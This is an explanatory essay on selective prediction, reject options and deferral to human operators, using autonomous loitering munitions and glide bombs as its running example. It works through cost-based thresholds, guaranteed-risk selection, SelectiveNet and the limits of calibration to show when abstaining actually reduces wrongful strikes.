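# Selective prediction and learning to defer as a basis for weapons that abstain

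## What it means for a weapon to abstain

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons since around 1980, mostly for use against missiles, aircraft, submarines and radars, in places with few civilians. Newer designs add a recogniser, a model trained on labelled pictures to assign what the sensor detects to a class such as "rocket launcher" or "lorry". Recognisers make mistakes, and a weapon that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher can kill the driver.

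Outside the military, machine-learning researchers have spent decades on models that do not answer every question. In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and declines others, ideally the ones it would get wrong. In learning to defer, the software hands particular cases to a person, so that a scan it reads badly goes to a radiologist. A munition using these ideas would hold fire when its picture of the scene is doubtful, but it is unclear what declining to answer would mean in flight. A hospital scan can wait until somebody looks at it, whereas a munition in flight has limited fuel, often no radio contact, and a target that may drive away.

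### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense uses the definition above in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are roughly today's precision-guided weapons. He also points out that officials often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that US policy does not contain. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021) distinguishes the two types by the order of events. A person chooses the target or target group before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

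Other bodies use similar words. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) quotes two of them in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The International Committee of the Red Cross refers to weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, while the 5 June 2026 draft text from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons lists three functions: identify, select and engage. The UN draft excludes any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. There is a good deal of disagreement despite the similar wording, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of a settled meaning as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons.

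The word "select" causes much of the difficulty. As Sari describes it, people set an autonomous weapon's target category, the features that identify a member of that category, and how certain a match must be. The weapon then looks for individual objects that fit. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, shows how small the machine's part can be. It lay anchored to the sea floor and listened for submarines, ignored ships on the surface, and released a torpedo when the sound matched a hostile submarine. People had chosen submarines as the target and decided what would count as one, but nobody chose the particular submarine.

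If a weapon holds fire on doubtful evidence, it does so because people decided before launch how much doubt was too much and found a quantity, measurable on board, that tracks that doubt.

### An engagement, step by step

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Its operator might send it to find rocket launchers in a district where lorries also drive. This example is deliberately difficult because many rocket launchers sit on a lorry chassis, and a launcher with its tubes lowered under a tarpaulin can look very much like a loaded lorry.

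After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a weapon close to this, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), to hunt ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and moved off. According to Work, it could fly out up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and destroy any object whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried that it would attack the wrong objects, and they worried more as the search area grew or the search went on longer.

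Military writers call the chain from first sighting to attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence. For the launcher-hunting munition it runs like this:

1. **Detect.** Software picks out a patch of the camera picture that may be a vehicle.
2. **Classify.** The recogniser assigns the patch to a class and attaches a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1.
3. **Compare.** The software checks the score for "rocket launcher" against a threshold that people set before the flight.
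4. **Strike or not.** At or above the threshold the munition dives. Below it, the munition does something else.

Older weapons compare objects with a stored library, and according to Work, the weapon will not start an attack if an object is not in the library. Some proposed designs add an ethical check between the comparison and the strike.

Abstention depends on the score in step 2. A recogniser learns from training data, here thousands of pictures that people have labelled "rocket launcher" or "lorry". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The recogniser then gives any new picture a score for each class, and the scores usually add up to one. With only two classes, a launcher score of 0.97 leaves 0.03 for "lorry". If the picture shows a tractor, the recogniser still divides the total between launcher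 and lorry, even if the training data contained no tractors.

Nothing in the training guarantees that labels scored 0.9 will be right nine times out of ten. If engineers inspected a hundred vehicles that all scored about 0.9 for "rocket launcher", they might find ninety launchers, but they might also find only sixty.

To learn which it is, they test the recogniser on labelled pictures held back from training, because a recogniser tends to do better on examples it was fitted to than on new ones. This calibration set shows how often the recogniser is right at each score, and they use it to choose the threshold. If vehicles that score above 0.9 are launchers nearly every time, 0.9 may be high enough. If not, they raise the threshold and accept that the munition will pass over more real launchers.

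### Four ways of not firing

If the threshold is 0.9, the munition dives on a vehicle that scores 0.97. When it leaves a vehicle alone, an observer on the ground sees only that nothing happened, which could have four quite different explanations.

The software may have scored the vehicle 0.04 for "rocket launcher" and therefore 0.96 for "lorry". It has then classified the vehicle as not a target, which is a confident answer even if it turns out to be wrong.

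Suppose the software gives a vehicle a score of 0.6. The score favours a launcher over a lorry but is well below the threshold that people set, so the software abstains. It withholds the decision, and the weapon does not strike.

With a radio link, the munition could instead defer by sending the picture of the 0.6 vehicle to its operator. This may still end in a strike, but the operator, rather than the munition, makes the decision on this vehicle.

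Finally, a weapon aborts when it breaks off an engagement that has already begun, as when a diving munition pulls up. Aborting differs from the other three more in its timing than in its reason. An operator may order it, or a rule unconnected with recognition may trigger it. The recogniser may also produce a lower score as the vehicle fills the picture, in which case the abort is a late abstention.

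People who argue about weapons that "decline to fire" often mean different things. Some mean a weapon that classifies an object as a non-target, and others mean one that abstains from classifying it. The difference doesn't matter to a lorry driver whom the weapon spares, but the two call for different equipment and produce different evidence in testing. If a weapon holds fire on a real launcher because it classified it as something else, the recogniser has made an error, whereas if it abstained, the system may be working as intended.

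### When abstaining makes no difference

Now take away the radio link and give the munition a single look at each vehicle. The lorry at 0.04 and the doubtful vehicle at 0.6 get the same treatment, because in both cases the munition flies on. Compare two rules that an engineer might write:

- Strike if the launcher score is 0.9 or more; otherwise do not.
- Strike if the launcher score is 0.9 or more; record "lorry" if it is 0.1 or less; abstain in between.

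A weapon would strike exactly the same vehicles under either rule, because whatever protection the longer rule offers comes from the figure 0.9, which the shorter rule also contains. Adding an "abstain" category to such a weapon only adds a word to the log file. That word may later help someone see how often the recogniser had difficulty, but it doesn't prevent any strikes during the flight.

So a real third option exists only if the middle scores set off some different action. The munition can look again, wait or ask.

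Looking again means making another pass, perhaps lower or from another side. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells a small loitering munition called the Mini Harpy with an "abort and re-attack capability" and at least 80 minutes of endurance, which allows for some repeat passes, though each one burns fuel. Another picture is also less useful if the cause of the doubt remains. A tarpaulin that makes a lorry resemble a launcher from the north will probably do the same from the south.

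Waiting makes sense when time will resolve the uncertainty. If a vehicle's crew raises launch tubes, for example, that more or less settles whether it is a rocket launcher. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a munition for attacking radars, waits in a similar way. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, a survey of 24 such weapons from open sources, report the makers' claim that it can loiter for more than 500 kilometres of flight after losing a radar's signal, in case the radar comes back on. But a mobile rocket launcher may fire or leave while the weapon waits.

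A weapon can defer to a person only if it has a data link and an operator at the other end. The Harop, another IAI munition, has both. Watts and Bode describe an operator who watches its video over a two-way link, picks the target and can call off the attack. On the Mini Harpy, the radar seeker can point the camera at a suspected target so that the operator can inspect it before approving a strike. LOCAAS had no such arrangement. Work thinks a data link could have solved its problem, since the directive requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement in the intended time to either end it or seek operator input. But the link would have raised the cost and created new weaknesses for the enemy to exploit. Making abstention depend on an operator is a difficult trade, because part of the military appeal of an autonomous weapon is that it keeps working where radio does not.

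What it means for a munition to abstain also depends on how its flight ends. A munition that abstains on every vehicle it meets is still in the air with a live warhead and dwindling fuel. Watts and Bode note that if IAI's Harpy NG cannot locate the target its operator designated, it can follow a programmed instruction to attack a secondary target or to ditch in a chosen area. If it is programmed to attack a secondary target, failing to find one object leads it to attack another, and it holds fire only until its fuel gets low.

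### The Harpy and its abort rule

Sari models two existing weapons to show how much of target selection can pass to the machine. He calls these models ideal types, so they are not full accounts of how any air force uses the weapons.

The older weapon is the Harpy, which IAI began developing in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure, advertises a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Watts and Bode give it a range of 200 kilometres and nine hours in the air. Before launch, its users program it to fly to a loitering area, and they need not know where any radar is. There it circles and compares each radar signal it detects with a stored database of known hostile systems. When it finds a match, it dives on the source. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy automatically breaks off and resumes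 circling.

The Harpy, a weapon already in service, aborts its dive if the target radar stops transmitting. This differs from abstention because the abort depends on whether the signal is still there, not on how likely the match is to be correct. If the Harpy has mistakenly matched a harmless radar to an entry in its database, it will keep diving as long as that radar transmits. It will also abort an attack on a correctly identified hostile radar if the crew switches the radar off.

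The rule may even favour the wrong party. An air-defence crew that expects radar-hunting weapons has good reason to switch off its radar when it suspects one is overhead, while the staff of a harmless radar have no such reason and will probably leave theirs running.

The rule is still reasonable. The radio-frequency seeker is the only sensor that Watts and Bode list for the standard Harpy, so when the signal stops, the weapon has lost what it was steering by. Switching off the radar also stops it guiding missiles, which is part of what the attacker wanted. And the rule is easy to test by turning a radar off and seeing what the weapon does. But it is a safety mechanism, like a fuse or a safety catch, and doesn't show that weapons can already judge their own reliability.

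For the Harpy, reliability matters earlier, when it compares the signal with the database. Sari describes the system as matching an emission "to the required level of confidence", which people have set in advance. The Harpy does not attack if the signal falls short of that level, and this is the closest it comes to abstaining. It benefits greatly from identifying its target by the feature that defines the category, since its users want to hit hostile radars that are transmitting, and hostile transmissions are what it detects. The launcher-hunting munition lacks this advantage because no feature in a camera image identifies rocket launchers the way a radar beam identifies radars.

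### The SPICE-250 and the trouble with learned recognition

That puts the launcher-hunter much closer to Sari's other weapon, the SPICE-250, a gliding bomb from the Israeli company Rafael with a range of 100 kilometres and a 75-kilogram warhead. The bomb recognises targets with a learned model and an electro-optical sensor, but in normal use it is not autonomous in the sense above. *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) reports the company's announcement that the pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a target to each bomb, which then homes in by itself or with a human in the loop.

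But the boundary can move. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Gideon Weiss, a marketing executive at Rafael, was asked whether the bomb would pick a secondary target if it could not find the original. He said this was a matter for users' policies and rules of engagement, and that automatic selection of a secondary target might come as a later upgrade. Sari goes further in a thought experiment, imagining a weapon of this kind that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions were unknown at launch. It would sort what it finds, rank the candidates and confirm the match before striking.

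The bomb Weiss describes has two of the four ways of not firing. Users can set the recognition probability that the bomb must reach, which is a threshold in the sense of step 3, and failing to reach it is a reason to abstain. People can also abort the attack or redirect the bomb through a two-way data link until a few seconds before impact. Unlike the Harpy's rule, the recognition threshold concerns the weapon's own reliability. Whether the threshold works depends on the data the recogniser learned from.

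Weiss acknowledged that recognition holds up better in real life the more closely the data used to model a target represent that target. He added that the recognition system and its updates have to outpace an enemy who conceals vehicles or changes their appearance and tactics. Sari makes a related point from a legal perspective, that a learned recogniser works from proxy features, which are visible traits that stand in for what the attacker cares about. The outline of launch tubes is a proxy for being a rocket launcher. The colour of the paint may be another, as may the kind of road the launchers happened to be standing on in the training pictures.

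Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the calibration data and the conditions of use. For example, the engineers may have photographed launchers in summer while the munition flies over snow, or the enemy may have started to hang netting over its equipment. Rafael's plan to learn from data recorded on earlier launches would help the recogniser keep up with such shifts, but each update changes the recogniser, so calibration figures measured before the update describe the earlier version.

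Other shifts change the mix of vehicles but not how they look. Suppose the calibration set for the launcher-hunting munition holds 500 launchers and 500 lorries (all the numbers here are invented). At a threshold of 0.9, the recogniser passes 400 launchers and 5 lorries. Nearly 99 per cent of the vehicles it passes are launchers, so the engineers approve it. The district where the munition flies has 5 launchers and 500 lorries. If the recogniser passes the same proportion of each type there, it will pass 4 launchers and 5 lorries. More than half of the vehicles it passes will then be lorries, and the munition will not abstain on any of them because they all score at least 0.9.

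## The reject option and selective prediction

At a threshold of 0.9, the launcher-hunting munition attacked more lorries than launchers in a district full of lorries, and we gave no reason for choosing 0.9. Researchers have two main ways of choosing a threshold. They can derive it from how bad each possible mistake would be, or they can measure the error rate at different thresholds and pick one that meets a target.

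The cost method came first. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as statistical inference. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. A rejection was a character for which the machine gave no reading, hence the name "reject option". His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule, now called Chow's rule, and relates the error rate under that rule to the rejection rate.

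### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, given what the munition has sensed. Suppose that a wrongful strike on a lorry costs L, a missed launcher costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the munition strikes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it flies on, the expected cost is pM. Striking is cheaper when

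(1 − p)L < pM, that is, when p > L/(L + M).

With L = 99 and M = 1, the munition should strike only if p exceeds 0.99. The threshold depends only on the ratio L/M. A ratio of nine gives a threshold of 0.9, so engineers who choose 0.9 have in effect decided, whether or not anybody discussed it, that wrongly striking a lorry is nine times as bad as missing a launcher.

If the munition has a radio link, it can refer a vehicle to its operator at a penalty r, which covers the operator's time, the fuel burned while circling, and the chance that the launcher drives off. For simplicity, r is the same for every vehicle, though a better rule would also model how often the operator is wrong.

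If r is 0.2, referral has a lower expected loss than flying on when p exceeds 0.2, because the expected loss from flying on is p. The expected loss from striking is 99(1 − p), so referral is better than striking until p reaches 1 − 0.2/99, or about 0.998. The munition should therefore fly on when p is below 0.2, refer the vehicle when p is between 0.2 and about 0.998, and strike when p is higher.

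| Probability of a launcher | Cost of striking | Cost of flying on | Cost of referring | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | fly on |
| 0.6 | 39.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | refer |
| 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0.2 | refer |
| 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.999 | 0.2 | strike |

Without a link, the munition would have struck the vehicle at 0.995, so referral gives a possible lorry driver some protection in this case. But most of the referral zone, from 0.2 to 0.99, covers vehicles that the munition would otherwise have left alone, and some of those referrals will end in strikes. Whether referral lowers the total number of strikes depends on how many vehicles fall on each side of 0.99 and on what the operator decides.

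Awkwardly, the rule also lowers the strike threshold when the link fails. At p = 0.99, striking and flying on both have an expected loss of 0.99, so referral is worthwhile only if its expected loss is lower than that (in general, lower than LM/(L + M)). If an enemy jams the radio, the weapon can't refer, and the threshold that minimises expected loss drops from 0.998 back to 0.99. An army could keep 0.998 in all conditions, but it would have to decide to do so, because minimising expected loss gives the lower threshold.

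Most of the literature uses a more symmetrical version, in which either kind of error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the model answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If a wrongful strike instead costs 99 and a miss still costs 1, the lower boundary stays at 0.2 and the upper one rises from 0.8 to 0.998. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the general rule for any set of costs, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost unless abstaining costs less.

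If an operator can inspect only a limited number of pictures an hour, the system may need a cap on referrals instead of a penalty for each one. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) proves that, when all errors count equally, the best policy under a cap still abstains on the most ambiguous cases, those with p nearest to one half.

### Who chooses the costs

Somebody has to decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one dead lorry driver. That decision belongs to the government that fields the weapon and the commanders who use it, advised by their lawyers. Engineers have no special competence to make it. The government and commanders may not want to write the number down.

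The penalties for abstaining and for making an error are also hard to compare. Franc and colleagues note that an explicit penalty for abstaining is difficult to set when its units differ from those of the penalty for an error, and here the units are human lives and minutes of an operator's time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, invite the reader to imagine setting such penalties for disengaging a car's autopilot. For a munition, the penalties also change from one vehicle to the next. Missing a launcher that is about to fire on a town is worse than missing an empty one, and a lorry may carry one driver or thirty passengers. A single pair of penalties fixed before the flight averages over situations that a commander on the spot would treat quite differently.

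Instead of assigning numerical penalties to errors and abstentions, the army could set a target error rate, such as no more than one wrongful strike in a thousand. Or it could demand that the weapon act on a certain share of vehicles and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three cases. The system estimates the expected loss on each input, answers when that loss is below some threshold, and abstains when it is above. A target error rate therefore lets officials avoid stating what a driver's life is worth, but they still have to make that judgement, since each strike threshold corresponds to some ratio of penalties.

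### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probability p, but a munition has only a recogniser's estimate of it. Suppose the recogniser gives a vehicle 0.999 when the true probability is 0.97. The munition strikes at an apparent expected loss of 0.099, but the actual expected loss is 2.97, and it should have referred the vehicle. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

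An error in p matters only if it puts a vehicle on the wrong side of a boundary. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* gives the example of a boundary at 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The munition's boundaries are 0.2 and 0.998, and the upper one is demanding because distinguishing 0.998 from 0.99 means distinguishing two lorries per thousand vehicles from ten.

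Chow's rule, like the threshold of 0.9, can go wrong when the mix of vehicles changes. Suppose a score of 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1, is correct when there are equal numbers of launchers and lorries. With a hundred lorries for every launcher, the odds fall by a factor of a hundred, to about 10 to 1, and p is only 0.91. Striking that vehicle has an expected loss of about 9, compared with 0.2 for referring it.

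### A predictor and a selection function

The measuring method starts from a definition that does not mention costs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor, f, assigns a label to every input. The selection function, g, determines whether the system gives out that label: g(x) = 1 means that it answers on input x, and g(x) = 0 means that it abstains. (They also allow values in between, for systems that decide partly at random.) Two quantities then describe performance:

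- Coverage is the average of g over all inputs, which is the share on which the system answers.
- Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs. If every error counts as 1, it is the error rate among the answers.

In the invented calibration set of 500 launchers and 500 lorries, the recogniser passed 400 launchers and 5 lorries at a threshold of 0.9. If only those count as answers, coverage is 40.5 per cent (405 of 1,000) and selective risk is 1.2 per cent (5 of 405).

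The usual definition, though, also counts a confident "lorry" as an answer, which can be very misleading for a weapon. In the district with 5 launchers and 500 lorries, the munition strikes 4 launchers and 5 lorries. If it also labels 450 of the other lorries correctly and with high confidence, it has given 459 answers, of which 5 are wrong. Coverage is 91 per cent and selective risk is 1.1 per cent, yet five of its nine strikes hit lorries. Geifman and El-Yaniv studied only losses that count all errors alike, and left separate control of false positives and false negatives for later work. Anyone who applies their method to a weapon should therefore treat a case as accepted only if the weapon would strike the vehicle, as the calculations for the munition below do.

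The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) groups the ways to build g by how closely g is tied to the predictor. A separate filter can screen each picture before it reaches the predictor. More commonly, g depends on the predictor's output, as when engineers set a threshold on the confidence score. A single model can also learn both functions together.

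The survey also distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies where the model can't separate the classes, like a launcher and a loaded lorry under the same kind of tarpaulin. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, like a tractor in front of the launcher-hunting munition. A separate filter suits novelty because it only has to compare a picture with the training set. It usually does little for ambiguity because it has no information about where the predictor makes mistakes. Chow's rule concerns ambiguity and doesn't prevent a recogniser from giving the tractor a launcher score of 0.999.

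### Trading coverage for risk

Raising the threshold normally lowers both coverage and selective risk. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how many answers a system must give up to reach a certain error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measured points on this curve using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and aircraft. They trained an ordinary network that got 6.79 per cent of the test pictures wrong when it answered all of them. When they let it abstain if its highest class score was low, the error rate among its answers fell to 2.89 per cent at 90 per cent coverage, 1.05 per cent at 80 per cent, and 0.42 per cent at 70 per cent, about one-sixteenth of the original rate.

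Rejecting more inputs may not bring the error rate down to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the case where the system must never err on an input it answers, which they call "perfect learning". They assumed noise-free data, meaning that some rule in the set of candidate rules labels every input correctly. Their strategy keeps all the rules that fit the training examples without error and answers only where those rules agree. Since the true rule is among them, an answer cannot be wrong. If the set of candidate rules is finite, the guaranteed limit on the share of rejected inputs is inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

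With infinitely many candidate classifiers, the guarantee of coverage can disappear. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this happens even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. For some data distributions, any learner that ensures zero error must reject everything. They conclude that aiming for very small risks may in general mean very high rejection rates. These results also assume noise-free data, and that assumption fails if a launcher and a lorry can produce the same picture, because no rule can then label both correctly.

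A munition can avoid all wrongful strikes by never striking, so evaluating one requires both its error rate, to judge whether it is safe, and its coverage, to judge whether it is useful.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A measured error rate can be low by luck. If the munition would have struck 50 test vehicles and all were launchers, its true error rate might still be several per cent. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method, which they call selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this. It starts from a network that somebody has already trained and needs four further things: a confidence score, a set of labelled cases, a target error rate, and a small probability δ of the guarantee being wrong. It then runs as follows:

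1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence score.
2. Take a score from the middle of the list as a trial threshold, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Keep halving the range until it closes.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution, the same mathematics that describes repeated coin tosses. Suppose that n accepted cases contain k errors. The bound is the error rate b at which k errors or fewer would turn up with probability exactly δ:

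Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If the true rate were higher than b, so few errors would be an even less likely result. Because the search tries several thresholds and any of them might look good by chance, the method divides δ by the number of trials, which is roughly the base-two logarithm of the number of labelled cases.

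Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 cases to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with δ set at one in a thousand. For a target error rate of 1 per cent, the method produced a bound of 0.99 per cent. On the cases reserved for checking, the network answered 78.6 per cent and got 0.92 per cent of its answers wrong. Coverage was far lower on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a stronger network answered only 26 per cent of cases at a target of 2 per cent. Coverage at the same target rose to 59 per cent when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

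The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution, which can easily fail to be true on a battlefield. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted cases. Franc and colleagues show that the best rule for a target average can accept individual cases whose own risk is above the target, because safer cases bring the average down. Suppose a weapon strikes 1,000 vehicles. For 990 of them the chance of a mistake is 0.05 per cent, and for the other ten it is 5 per cent. The average is just under 0.1 per cent, so the weapon meets a target of 0.1 per cent while attacking ten vehicles that each had a 5 per cent chance of being a lorry. Chow's rule would have referred those ten, or left them alone, because it applies to each vehicle separately.

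### How many test cases it takes

The binomial bound also gives a minimum size for a test. Suppose that an army wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the munition's strikes would be wrongful. The best possible test contains no errors at all. With k = 0, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Put b = 0.001 and δ = 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

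So the test needs about 3,000 accepted cases without an error. If the true error rate were 0.1 per cent, a run of that length without errors would still happen one time in twenty. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. These figures are for a threshold fixed in advance. If the engineers also use the data to search for the threshold, they need more cases. With 10,000 labelled cases, the method accounts for 14 trials, and the run without errors has to be about 5,600 cases long.

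Only vehicles that the munition would strike count towards the 3,000. In the district with 5 launchers among 505 vehicles, a good recogniser would strike about one vehicle in a hundred, so the army would have to film and identify about 300,000 vehicles. Adding extra launchers to the test set instead would not help much. If the munition strikes 4 of the 5 launchers, it can strike no more than about 8 lorries per million if wrongful strikes are to stay below 0.1 per cent of all strikes. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the army would have to test the munition on about 370,000 lorries without a mistake.

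The cases must also be independent. A hundred frames from one video of one launcher are much closer to one case than to a hundred, and 3,000 pictures from a single training ground share the same soil, light and paint.

### Training a network to abstain

In the 2017 method, engineers train the network to label every input and add the threshold afterwards. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued in 2019 that this wastes effort. They gave the example of an exam with ten questions, one for each topic in the course, from which students choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network, SelectiveNet, learns to label inputs at the same time as it learns which ones to label.

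SelectiveNet has a shared body that extracts features from the picture, followed by three output branches. One predicts the label. Another gives a selection score between 0 and 1, and the system answers if this score is above 0.5. The last is an auxiliary branch that also predicts the label but operates only during training. The designers choose a target coverage c, and training then minimises

(error on selected cases) + λ · max(0, c − actual coverage)².

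The second term is a penalty for selecting too few cases. Without it, the network could push its error towards zero by selecting almost nothing. The weight λ, which the authors set at 32, controls how heavily a shortfall counts. Half of the training signal comes from this expression and half from the auxiliary branch, which labels every picture. Without the auxiliary branch, the network would concentrate on part of the training set before it had learned useful basic features, and would tend to settle on the wrong part.

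On CIFAR-10 at 80 per cent coverage, this reduced the error from 1.05 per cent, for the plain threshold, to 0.86 per cent. On a set of cat and dog pictures at the same coverage, it cut the error from 0.68 to 0.35 per cent. On photographs of house numbers at 95 per cent coverage, it made no difference. These gains are useful, but the plain threshold already provided most of the benefit of abstaining. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a later large-scale comparison in which thresholding the highest class score was often hard to beat.

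SelectiveNet also missed its coverage target. With a target of 75 per cent, it answered 80 per cent of the test cases, while a plain threshold chosen on the training data answered 64 per cent. Adjusting the threshold on new pictures fixes this, and the pictures need no labels, because coverage depends only on how many of them the system accepts. An army could therefore correct coverage in the field using pictures of unidentified vehicles, but to check the error rate it would need to know what each vehicle was.

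When Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the features inside SelectiveNet, rejected pictures from different classes, such as aircraft, ships and birds, were badly mixed. In an ordinary network, the classes stayed fairly well separated even among rejected pictures. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that SelectiveNet uses no capacity to separate cases it will not answer. If so, a munition built this way that refers doubtful pictures to an operator should not send its own guess with them, because the guess would be least reliable where the operator needed help.

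### Why ranking matters more than calibration

All these systems accept cases that score above a threshold and decline the rest. If the threshold is set using measured errors, the scores only have to rank the cases correctly and need not be true probabilities.

Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful abstention, as two extreme recognisers show. The first gives every vehicle a score of 0.9 and is right nine times out of ten, so it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either all the vehicles or none. The second is very badly calibrated because it gives every vehicle a score between 0.51 and 0.60 although it is right far more often than that. All its mistakes score below 0.53, so a threshold of 0.53 removes them.

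Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with a perfect ordering, in which every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. A recogniser that is right on 90 per cent of all cases could then answer 90 per cent of them without any error. At 95 per cent coverage it would have to include some mistakes, and its accuracy could be at most 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 per cent. The difference between this ideal and the accuracy actually achieved is the selective classification gap. They bound it at each level of coverage by the sum of five terms:

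gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + deployment slack.

Bayes noise is uncertainty that no model could remove, because the same input sometimes goes with different labels. If a tarpaulin makes a launcher and a lorry look identical to the camera, a larger network won't help, though another sensor might. Approximation error arises when the model is too simple to capture the best available rule, so more capacity reduces it. For example, a linear model may fail to separate vehicles that a deep network tells apart easily.

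Ranking error is the accuracy that the system loses by accepting the wrong cases. At 40 per cent coverage, for example, it is the predictor's average chance of being right on the 40 per cent of cases where that chance is highest, minus its average chance of being right on the 40 per cent that the system actually accepts. The predictor's labels are the same in both averages, so the difference comes entirely from the scores.

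Statistical noise comes from setting and checking the threshold on a limited number of cases. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as much data. Deployment slack covers problems that arise in practice, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift, and Rabanser and Papernot's experiments show the gap growing as the shift worsens. The terms are not fully separate. A more capable network often reduces both approximation error and ranking error, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the gap each causes.

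Recalibration does little to reduce ranking error. Many recalibration methods replace each score with a corrected one while keeping the order, so that 0.95 might become 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.70. The system then accepts the same vehicles as before at any coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can reorder a few cases when there are many classes, but not when there are only two, such as launcher and lorry, because the winning probability then always rises with the difference between the two raw outputs.

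Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with a hundred classes. Temperature scaling made the scores much better calibrated but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Their disagreements add information about which cases are hard, so averaging can change the order in which cases are ranked. A munition using this method would have to run five networks on each picture instead of one.

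Calibration still matters if engineers take the threshold of 0.998 straight from Chow's rule, because predictions scored 0.998 must then be correct 99.8% of the time. If they instead choose the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases, they can use uncalibrated scores, but only as long as those cases resemble the ones the munition will encounter. Both methods work poorly if the scores don't reliably rank correct predictions above incorrect ones.

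If the scores rank cases poorly enough, raising the threshold can reduce accuracy among the accepted cases. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, a preprint mainly about recommendation systems and medical triage, proves that this accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of scores in which the system is right more often than it is above the band. The proof is short, and Doku calls the conditions straightforward, but they are easy to overlook. Suppose that the recogniser was trained on pictures of clean, uncovered launchers. Real launchers are muddy and half hidden, so many score between 0.90 and 0.98, while a few lorries carrying stacks of pipe score higher. If 90 launchers and 1 lorry score in that band, and 40 launchers and 4 lorries score above it, a threshold of 0.90 gives 5 wrongful strikes in 135,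 or 3.7 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.98 gives 4 in 44, or 9.1 per cent.

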